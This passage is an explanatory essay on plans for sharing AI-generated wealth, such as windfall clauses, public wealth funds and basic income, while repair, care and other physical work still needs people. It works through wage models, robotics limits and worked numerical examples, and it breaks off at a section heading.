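# Sharing AI Wealth While Some Physical Work Still Needs People

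## What is an AI windfall, and why might physical work still need people?

Artificial intelligence may one day produce much of what people buy while requiring few workers, and there are many plans for sharing the proceeds. Most of these plans are designed for a future that needs little human work. But software could also take over office work while people are still needed for physical work such as repairs.

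In a hypothetical town, software keeps the accounts, answers the council's letters and settles insurance claims, and every adult receives the same monthly payment from the profits. At two in the morning in February, a water main bursts. Sensors detect the drop in pressure, and software works out which valves to close. But the town still needs a crew of three right away to free a valve that has rusted shut, dig through wet ground around an unmapped cable, and bolt a clamp onto the old iron pipe, largely by feel.

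The town's profits are an AI windfall, meaning profits or national income from AI that far exceed what investors would normally earn and so are available for sharing. A company that earns an ordinary return on its data centres has no windfall. The monthly payment is a dividend, a regular cash payment to every member of a society out of shared wealth, regardless of work or income. A retired clerk, a member of the repair crew and someone who has never held a job all get the same sum. The crew's job is remaining physical work, meaning manual tasks that people must still do because machines cannot do them, or cannot do them cheaply enough. The labour share is the part of total income that people receive for working; the rest goes to owners of capital. If the town produces $100 million a year and pays $60 million in wages, its labour share is 60%. If software then raises output to $300 million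 while wages fall to $15 million, the labour share falls to 5%.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* why economists expect a fall of that kind. In their model, output depends on physical capital (buildings, machines, computers, robots) and on cognitive input, which people or AI can supply. Labour's share of income stays stable while AI is only a tool. Once AI can replace people in every essential task, that share collapses and nearly all income goes to capital. Far fewer people own capital than can do cognitive work, which is why there is interest in sharing AI wealth. The paper cites US Gini coefficients (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

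But people contribute only thinking in this model. Machines carry out every physical action, on instructions from a human or an AI. A footnote applies to jobs like repairing the burst main. In it, the economists allow that replacing manual work may take longer than replacing mental work, and that a shortage of robots might favour manual workers for a time.

### Why some manual work may stay with people

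Industrial robots work well because engineers arrange the factory around them, so that the same part arrives in the same spot thousands of times a day. Engineers can't do this for a job like repairing a burst water main. Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, meaning doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. It gave the example of cleaning a home, since every home has different things in different places. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that surprises halfway through a job, such as a stuck bolt or a child running into the kitchen, force the robot to plan again.

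Touch is another obstacle for robots. A human hand has roughly two dozen ways of moving and about 17,000 touch sensors, and Newman argues that robot hands match it on only one measure at a time. Some have 27 ways of moving. Some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made those sensors survive heavy use. Soft materials are a good test of touch. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. Even so, Chinese garment factories already have robots from a sewing-technology company, Aitu, so touch is not a permanent barrier.

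Robots also lack the kind of training data that chatbots had. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of recorded hand movements exists, so companies have to make it. Reuters reporters visited a training centre in southern China for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) and watched people in headsets steer humanoid robots through sorting crates and packaging noodles. A novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the industry has around 500,000 hours of real-world data, while truly capable machines would need an estimated 100 million hours, or 200 times as much.

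People may also keep much of the work that machines could do, because the machines would cost more than they save. As a made-up example, suppose a pipe-repair robot can replace a whole crew. It costs $200,000, lasts five years and needs $20,000 a year in upkeep and supervision, which comes to $60,000 a year. A crew of three, each paid $40 an hour, costs $960 for an eight-hour repair. The robot therefore saves money only where mains burst more than 62 times a year, so it would be worth buying for a city with 400 bursts a year but not for a town with 40.

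If the crew's pay doubles, the break-even point drops to about 31 bursts, and the town buys the robot too. So the line between human and machine work depends partly on wages, which is why models of pay matter here. Higher wages make it worthwhile to automate small, scattered jobs that machines could already do, but they won't produce a machine that nobody knows how to build.

Law and personal preference can keep people doing a task even when a good, cheap machine exists. Someone who needs help washing may want a person to do it, and a government may require a licensed person to sign off a gas connection. Marco Wang, a market analyst at Interact Analysis, considers the lack of safety standards one of the key barriers to using humanoids around people. The evidence on care robots is also limited. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) describes a 2025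 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. She notes that these results do not show that the humanoids now sold for homes can safely give personal care.

### What robots do for pay in late 2026

Robots are already common in places where the surroundings change little. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. South Korea has the most per manufacturing employee, with 1,066 robots for every 10,000, compared with a world average of 152. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots for use outside factories in 2025. The largest group, 117,000, moves goods.

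The open question is about machines that could go where a repair crew goes, and these have done little paid work so far. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) collects the main cases. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage crates) at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Employers pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own buildings. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Salvador gives the operating time as about 1,250 hours, which works out at about 72 parts an hour, and notes that BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Each robot did one task in one controlled area. GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids into its warehouses over four years if the trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of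 up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

Estimates differ on how many humanoid robots do useful work. Sellers cites the research firm IDC, which estimates that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and that about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 for the same months, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. The two may be classifying similar buyers differently, since a robot that greets shoppers is in commercial use but does no repairs. The latest growth also suggests this. HumanoidMegaHub, which tracks the industry, relays an estimate by Counterpoint Research of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, with theme parks, shops and public venues behind most of the increase.

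Homes are the closest available test of how robots handle unfamiliar surroundings. In September 2026 Figure sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 houses in the San Francisco Bay Area that they had never been in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. The same robot with the same task training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, had a 9% success rate. Even 56% is well short of what a useful helper would need. If chores succeed independently of one another, the robot has about an 18% chance of completing three in a row. The robot is also slow. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from 智东西, reports that folding four towels took over five minutes in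 Figure's own footage. A rival company, 1X, takes orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, which still relies on people for some work, since owners can book a remote human to supervise the chores it cannot yet manage alone.

### How long the gap might last

Newman describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI circles that once AI in data centres takes over intellectual labour, AI in humanoid bodies will soon take over physical labour. He doubts it, but the argument for it is serious. People can already drive cars, fly drones and steer robots through chores from a distance, so the machines must be capable of the movements but lack a good enough mind. An AI that could do any remote job would have to be good at spatial reasoning and at learning on the job, and would learn to control a machine much as a person does. Engineers could change the tasks it still could not do, by building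 pipes with fittings that a machine can grip, or by swapping out a whole broken unit and repairing it later on a bench. Car makers have shown how to build complicated machines by the million. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% fits this argument well.

The slower view is that some manual work will still need people for decades. At the training centre in southern China, people already control the robots, yet even an experienced trainer gets only one usable movement in 50 attempts. Perhaps the bar for usable training data is high, or the headsets are clumsy. Still, the low success rate suggests that better thinking alone will not be enough while robots' hands and sensors stay as they are. Old buildings and pipes will also slow automation. A new district can be designed for machines, but the iron main under a side street was laid for people with spanners, and the town will not dig up every street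 to make it suitable for robots. Machines must also become cheaper than human workers in each place separately, which could take a very long time where wages are low.

Forecasts for humanoid robots vary widely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The home trials suggest otherwise. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, said the same month that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Tesla expects to start selling its Optimus robot to other companies around the end of 2027, Sellers reports, while the consultancy Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production in factories or supply chains through 2028. Wang puts the commercial turning point after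 2032. The International Federation of Robotics rules out mass adoption in factories or private households in the near and medium term. Even Morgan Stanley's projection of nearly a billion humanoids is for 2050.

Optimists can reply that such forecasts assume today's pace of engineering, which capable AI would speed up. They may be right, but there would still be some years when AI had taken over office work and there weren't yet enough robots to do the physical work. People might be needed for much longer to do one-off jobs in cramped spaces where they have to work by feel. A dividend could arrive at the start of this gap, whether it lasts five years or forty.

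Repair crews go out at two in the morning in large part because they have to pay for rent and groceries, and a dividend big enough to live on would cover both. The plans for sharing AI wealth differ in how they treat people who keep working, but all of them have to address who will do the remaining work, and on what terms, if the dividend lets people refuse it.

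## What would happen to pay for the remaining physical work?

Suppose the town has not yet started paying its dividend. Software has taken over the accounts and insurance claims, and the repair crew still lives on wages. Whether those wages rise or fall depends on how easily machines can replace the crew and how many former clerks want to join it. Once it began, the dividend would also change the lowest pay people would accept.

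In most models of pay, if employers compete for workers, they bid pay up to the value of what one more worker adds to output, so a crew's pay can rise even if its members work no harder. For example, if software finds a leak to within a metre and sends the right clamp, the crew can fix three mains in a night instead of one, and employers will pay more to hire it.

### Why scarce manual work could pay well

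The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that if manual labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, employers raise the ratio of machines to labour by 2%. If the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income grows as it becomes scarcer relative to the other.

A made-up economy shows how much this matters. Let A be machine input (AI and the equipment it runs) and L be human manual labour, fixed at 1. If output is 2AL/(A+L), which has an elasticity of 0.5, machines and manual workers need each other, and output stays below 2 units however many machines there are. If output is instead (0.5√A + 0.5√L)², which has an elasticity of 2, machines can produce without workers, and 100 units of machine input would produce 25 units of output even if L were 0.

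| Machine input | Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% | 3.29 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 27.50 |

Wages rise in both versions, but the windfall available to share, which comes from machine owners' income, is very different. When machines are poor substitutes for manual work, that income shrinks as machines multiply, and even a 100% tax on it would raise only 9% of output at A = 10. When machines replace manual work easily, the same tax would raise 91% of output at A = 100. So the harder the remaining work is to replace, the more of the gain goes to the people who do it, and the smaller the windfall.

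Workers can receive a larger share of income and still earn less, though. With 100 units of machines, workers earn 2.75 if machines can replace them and 1.96 if they are indispensable, because the economy is much richer when machines can work alone.

The example also holds the number of machines fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each unit of machinery drops from 0.50 to under 0.02 as A rises from 1 to 10. Unless machines became extremely cheap, investors would probably stop buying them well before the return fell that far, and wages would rise less.

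### What happens when office workers join the crews

So far L has stayed at 1, but an AI that does office work leaves many people looking for other jobs. If they double the supply of manual labour while A is 10 and the elasticity is 0.5, the wage falls from 1.65 to 1.39. Existing manual workers take a 16% pay cut but still earn far more than the 0.50 they started with.

The inflow could be larger. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) put about 30% of US workers in physical jobs, based on whether they need to use their feet or legs. If the other 70% all moved into manual work, L would rise to about 3.3 and the wage in the made-up economy would fall to 1.13.

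Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, built a fuller model of this movement. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do remotely, and a physical sector for everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because someone has to be there. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and workers move between the two until pay is equal. AI then takes over a growing share of the intelligence tasks.

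Cheap, plentiful intelligence raises output and makes physical workers more useful, which pushes wages up. But it also moves people from office jobs into physical work, where each additional worker adds less than the last, which pushes wages down. In the baseline simulation, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

The effect on wages depends on how much AI and physical capital grow while automation spreads. Kording and Marinescu's baseline holds both fixed. When they let AI double every 24 months while automation spreads over five years, wages no longer fall. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off, because the fixed supply of workers and equipment limits what more intelligence can achieve. With growing AI, wages dip only when physical and intelligence work are also good substitutes, with an elasticity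 of 1.33, and they later recover and keep growing. Similarly, replaceable workers in the made-up economy are worse off with 10 units of machines but better off with 100.

Pay for physical work also depends on equipment, since thirty new recruits sharing one excavator will not lay much pipe. When Kording and Marinescu double the stock of physical capital in their model, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak, so they suggest subsidising investment in sectors such as construction and hospitality. They also suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way. Both measures would support the pay of people moving into physical work, though the tax would reduce total output.

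The late fall in wages is much less certain than the movement of workers. The baseline elasticity of 0.6 between the sectors comes from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, since no direct measurement exists. Kording and Marinescu chose two other baseline values to illustrate a rise and fall. One is the physical sector's weight in total output, which they set at 0.20. If it is 0.35 instead, wages rise throughout. The simulation therefore shows that a late fall is possible, but not how likely it is.

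They also treat all workers as identical, so a claims clerk could become a pipefitter immediately. In practice, training and licensing would slow the move, which would protect existing pipefitters' pay for a while and leave the clerks worse off. Displaced workers would probably crowd first into jobs that need little training, such as cleaning.

### How machines put a ceiling on pay

Kording and Marinescu assume that employers cannot profitably replace labour in the physical sector. If they can, even a machine that nobody has bought limits what workers can charge. The imaginary pipe-repair robot described earlier costs $60,000 a year, which in a town with 40 bursts a year is $1,500 per repair, or $62.50 for each hour that a crew of three would have worked. The crew now earns $40 an hour and could raise its pay to $62.50 before the town would buy the robot instead. In a city with 400 bursts,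 the limit would be $6.25 an hour.

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually make it possible to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, with computers controlling the machines, and he counts the energy they need as part of compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

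He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, and delivering goods. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and customer support. Restrepo called supplementary work "accessory work" in a July 2025 draft.

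He concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people could repair water mains while the rest of the economy grew. The price of repairs would climb until even a very expensive machine was worth running. The high pay in the made-up economy with an elasticity of 0.5 would therefore be temporary, because it would create a reason to automate the repairs. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. In the long run, no wage can exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work.

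Labour's share of income in Restrepo's model then falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the population does not. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and the long-run limit at perhaps 10⁵⁴, while one human brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. His figures imply that the fall could take a long time. At the low estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, so compute would have to grow about 700,000-fold before labour's share dropped to 10%, if income were divided in proportion to operations per second.

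Labor's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If the economy is efficient and they don't do this, they must be earning at least as much outside it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs something scarce that the zone would have to compete for, such as land or energy, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

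In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure than he is that workers would gain. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth whatever AI can do. Restrepo also compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, whereas today's workers would be moving from partial to full automation and could lose from that. Thompson and colleagues add that the ceiling may take a long time to matter. They cite an estimate that human workers would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks fell by half every year.

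Pay may not approach the ceiling smoothly. Restrepo describes two extreme cases. If compute is the limit, pay adjusts gradually because machines move into each task as they become affordable. If know-how is the limit, workers who can do what machines can't may earn large premiums, but their pay drops suddenly when someone works out how to automate the last of their tasks. Repairing burst mains looks more like the second case, since robots lack the skill to do it at any reasonable price.

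Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares these premiums to current pay in the building trades. According to Skillit, a hiring platform, US construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects, and some electricians earn $260,000. This boom comes from building data centres for AI and would fade if construction slowed, but it shows that pay can jump when a lot of money depends on a few skilled people.

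Pay could also fall much further than Restrepo expects. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group, considers AGI that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. These AI workers could multiply much faster than railways or factories, so each one would add less and less to output, and human pay would fall with theirs. In the made-up economy with an elasticity of 0.5, robots that do manual work count as part of L. If robots raise L from 1 to 100 while A stays at 10, the wage drops from 1.65 to 0.017.

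The essay gives a roughly one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years, though these are guesses. Its author also thinks faster innovation could raise wages for many years first, until technology nears its physical limits and land and energy become the constraint. If wages did fall that low, people could still live well on other income such as dividends.

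### What if AI directs the crew?

Before robots can do the physical work, AI could help people do it better. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a stage of "AI-directed human labour". Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them as they work and coordinates many people on complicated projects. Former office workers move into manual jobs because their thinking is no longer worth paying for. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could come early.

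Forethought estimates that physical output could grow about tenfold in this stage. It combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from office workers moving into physical work, which multiply to 12. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and each part of the estimate has problems.

Part of the evidence for the first doubling is that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but pay also varies with local living costs, experience and danger, which an earpiece can't change. Forethought also cites studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. This is better evidence, but some of that gap comes from strength and dexterity. The tripling comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but top firms often have better machines and customers as well as better managers. They may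 also already employ many of the best workers, in which case multiplying the two gains counts some of the difference twice.

The last doubling assumes that twice as many workers produce twice as much. With Kording and Marinescu's formula and baseline numbers for the physical sector, doubling the number of workers while their tools stay the same raises output by only about 40%. Replacing the final 2 in Forethought's multiplication with 1.4 lowers the total from 12 to about 8, before any correction to the other two factors.

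Pay might not rise much even if output rises a lot. In the made-up economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and A at 10, if each manual worker becomes six times as productive and the number of workers doubles, output grows about sixfold. But pay per worker rises only from 1.65 to 2.48, because manual work is less scarce. Most of the gain goes to the owners of machines, whose income rises from 0.17 to 5.95. AI direction would therefore make a bigger dividend affordable, by making manual work less of a bottleneck.

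### Why jobs outlast tasks

The models above mostly deal with tasks, but people are hired for jobs, which usually combine several tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn independently at random from all tasks, the job disappears with probability β^τ.

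If 90% of tasks are automated, a job with one core task has a 90% chance of disappearing. A job with ten core tasks disappears only if all ten are automated. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of such jobs would still need a person. At 99% automation, almost 10% of them would. A repair job that involves finding a valve, freeing it, digging and clamping can still need a person after most of those tasks are automated.

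Assuming that each task in a job is automated independently is a strong assumption, because the tasks are often alike. A robot that can free a rusted valve can probably fit a clamp too. If the tasks in each job were so similar that machines could do either all of them or none, 90% automation would remove 90% of the jobs, however many tasks each one had.

The formula also counts every job that needs a person at some point, even if the remaining work doesn't fill a day. Take 100 jobs with ten equally long tasks each. At 90% automation, about 65 jobs still need a person for at least one task, but only 100 of the 1,000 tasks are left, enough for ten full-time jobs. Employers will combine the remaining tasks where they can, for example by having one crew cover several towns. That is harder when the work is urgent and a crew has to be nearby, even at night.

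Edhan and Hellman find that near full automation, total wages and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate, so average pay per remaining job can stay level or even rise while total wages fall towards zero. A few people might then earn good money while most earned nothing from work. Whether more artificial labour raises or lowers total wages again depends on how easily it can replace human labour. In their model, it lowers them if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, so the threshold is 3 if that share is a third.

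Pay also depends on which tasks remain. Thompson and colleagues point to historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. If software diagnoses the fault and leaves the plumber to turn the spanner, many more people can do the remaining work. The plumber's skill is worth more if software instead handles the invoices and leaves the difficult joints.

### Where the models disagree

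The biggest disagreement is over whether machines will ever take over the physical work. Restrepo and Epoch AI's essay both assume that they can. Once robots can build more robots without human labour, Forethought expects their number to double about once a year at first, so its stage of AI-directed work might be short. Kording and Marinescu leave robots out, although they note that their model would work the same way if people did the tasks in one sector and machines did those in the other. Kording and Marinescu's results fit the years when physical work still needs people, and Restrepo's fit the years after that. Pay for physical work could rise for a decade because nobody can automate it, and then drop to what a robot costs.

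They also disagree about how much wealth AI creates while people are still needed. Kording and Marinescu argue that extra intelligence is worth less and less as long as the supply of workers and equipment is fixed. Forethought expects AI to make those workers far more productive. Growiec and colleagues find that nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but their model assumes that machines already do all the physical work. A plan that bases its estimate of AI wealth on that kind of model may promise more than an economy with too few repair crews can pay.

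The windfall may also depend on people staying in manual jobs. If a dividend paid out of machine income led half the manual workers to quit in the made-up economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and A at 10, L would fall from 2 to 1. The wage would rise from 1.39 to 1.65, but machine owners' income, which pays for the dividend, would fall by 70%, from 0.56 to 0.17.

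## How do the main plans for sharing AI wealth treat people who still work?

A dividend would be less likely to cause a shortage of repair workers if people were clearly better off working than not. Whether they would be depends on who pays for the dividend, what triggers the payments, who receives them, and whether earning a wage reduces them. Most of the best-known plans describe help for people without work in more detail than rewards for people who still work.

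### A promise that depends on profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggested that companies might sign it voluntarily to win goodwill, attract staff and lower the risk of harsh regulation. They set the windfall threshold at profits of about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product.

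The share a company gives away would rise in steps, much like income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | The firm's profits in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
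| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away a little under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration, and a final version might look very different.

Dividing $488 billion equally among ten billion people would give each about $49. Only a far more profitable firm could pay for a dividend people could live on. If one firm earned half of world output in 2060, the same rates would produce about $5,800 a person. But profits on that scale are unlikely while essential work is hard to automate, so the clause would pay least in an economy that still relied heavily on workers such as repair crews.

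O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money. The company would pay a separate body, which would distribute it, ideally across many countries. They describe the payments as a sort of "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to machines through no fault of their own. In a footnote, they accept that wages could rise with automation if machines are a poor substitute for people, as with the crew. But payments would depend on the firm's profits, not the job market. They could start while crews were in high demand, or never start even as clerks lost their jobs to a hundred moderately profitable firms.

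The clause still seems to be only a proposal. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses it alongside other ideas from the AI governance literature and names no company that has signed one. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave an organisation called the Windfall Trust a grant for working groups on economic policy (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The grant doesn't commit OpenAI to sharing its profits.

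Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* relays a Financial Times report from July 2026 that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had discussed a more immediate gift of 5% of the company to the US government. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that other AI developers could do the same, but there was no sign that any had agreed. Shared among roughly 340 million Americans, the OpenAI stake would be worth about $125 each, and paying out 5% of that value a year would give each person about $6.

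### Funds that own shares for the public

A public wealth fund can start paying before anyone earns a windfall, because it already owns assets that produce income. Alaska's Permanent Fund is the usual model. Alaskans created it by constitutional amendment in 1976, and the state made the first deposit in 1977. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, go into the fund, which invests them. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not the deposits, and lawmakers decide each year how much of the earnings to pay out as a dividend.

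Alaska's dividend pays every eligible resident the same amount, including children. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay, but they don't have to work or look for work, and the dividend doesn't shrink if they earn more. A full-time plumber and a retired teacher get the same payment, so the plumber loses none of it by working. In 2025 the fund held more than $89 billion and paid $1,000 a person. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the payments cost less than 1% of the fund.

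Norway's oil fund is much larger, at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). But Norway spends the returns on public services and pays no dividend. The choice between services and cash matters if physical work still needs people, because a state that provides home care has to find the carers, while households that receive cash have to find their own and pay whatever carers then charge.

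In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national fund for the United States as one of 20 policy ideas. The fund would invest long-term in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens, whatever their existing wealth. The Decoder notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the money for these investments would come from, leaving that to policymakers and AI companies. OpenAI also sets no start date. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

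The same proposal includes taxes, mainly to keep programmes such as Social Security and healthcare funded as wages shrink. Fortune (2026) lists higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI, as well as "taxes related to automated labor", which could include a tax on robots.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* gives more attention to people who still work than most other proposals do. It includes more jobs in care, education and community services, and direct financial support for people who look after others. Care involves a lot of lifting, washing and feeding, so this would support some remaining physical work. But the summary doesn't mention repair, construction or cleaning.

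Another idea is "efficiency dividends", in which employers turn productivity gains from AI into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours for their own staff, rather than payments to everyone. OpenAI suggests that employers and unions test a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay, and keep it if productivity holds up. A shorter week is easier in an office where software does a fifth of the work than on a repair crew. A crew that covers nights and weekends would need 25% more people to cover the same hours.

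According to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in June 2026, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. Their owners would bear the cost. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, or within 90 days of a new company reaching the threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public got a stake only in the AI part.

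The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans, in line with the more than $1,000 a person promised in the summary. The summary also says the payout could support healthcare, education and housing, but paying everyone $1,000 would use nearly all of it. A $12,000 dividend for everyone would need a fund of about $82 trillion at the same payout rate.

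The payments would not depend on work, so a plumber would receive the same as anyone else. A seven-member commission, including one representative of labour, would vote the fund's shares and have a duty to promote worker welfare. The commission could therefore press AI companies to treat their own staff better, but the summary contains nothing about staffing the jobs that machines can't do. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Even so, Zuckerman reports that President Trump planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Zuckerman suspects that a public stake might appeal to the companies as protection against regulation and competition.

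### Support that starts when jobs disappear

The AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, start from job losses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes basic income only if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour. Governments could fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, but he doesn't give an amount. He describes the need as long-term support for a significant fraction of the labour force, whereas a universal basic income would go to everyone. If governments supported only people without jobs, a person who joined a repair crew could lose the payment.

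Before that point, Amodei wants governments to slow job losses and help people move. One of his suggestions, wage insurance, would directly help office workers who take up physical work, because it compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Suppose a claims clerk who earned $60,000 joins a crew for $40,000, and the insurance covers half the loss. The clerk would get $10,000 a year on top of the crew wage. Amodei doesn't specify such terms, but any version would pay people only if they took a job. Plumbers already on the crew would get nothing unless their own pay fell and the rules covered that.

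Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for three levels of unemployment. At around 5%, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and easier licensing rules, all of which could help people enter the trades, along with wider access to investment accounts. At around 10%, the priority becomes more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for basic needs. Basic income and public wealth funds are included only for unprecedented levels of unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain what to do.

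An unemployment trigger could miss much of the harm if physical work still needs people. Suppose AI replaces 100 clerks and 95 of them find jobs as cleaners, which pushes cleaners' pay down by a third. Only 5% of the former clerks would be unemployed, but they and the existing cleaners would be much poorer. Anthropic recognises that people might keep working while their pay and job quality get worse, and wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment. But it describes its three scenarios by their unemployment rates, and doesn't say how far wages would have to fall before more support began.

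Universal basic capital would give people shares or other assets instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues describe a version, proposed by Garman in 2025, that would require large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue everyone an equal number of "supershares". The amount each firm owed could depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid paying by moving its headquarters abroad. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise some would soon own much more than others.

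Korinek and Lockwood include universal basic capital among the measures governments could adopt early, before AI has displaced many workers. Some versions already have political support. Anthropic wants existing investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies too. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies.

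Owning shares in robot companies would give repair crews some protection against a fall in wages. Restrepo's model allows a crew's pay to be high while robots can't do the job and then drop suddenly when they can. The same breakthrough would benefit the robots' owners, so the shares would pay more just as wages fell. While crews are scarce, though, the shares might pay little to people who can't do physical work.

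### Control over capital and the reward for work

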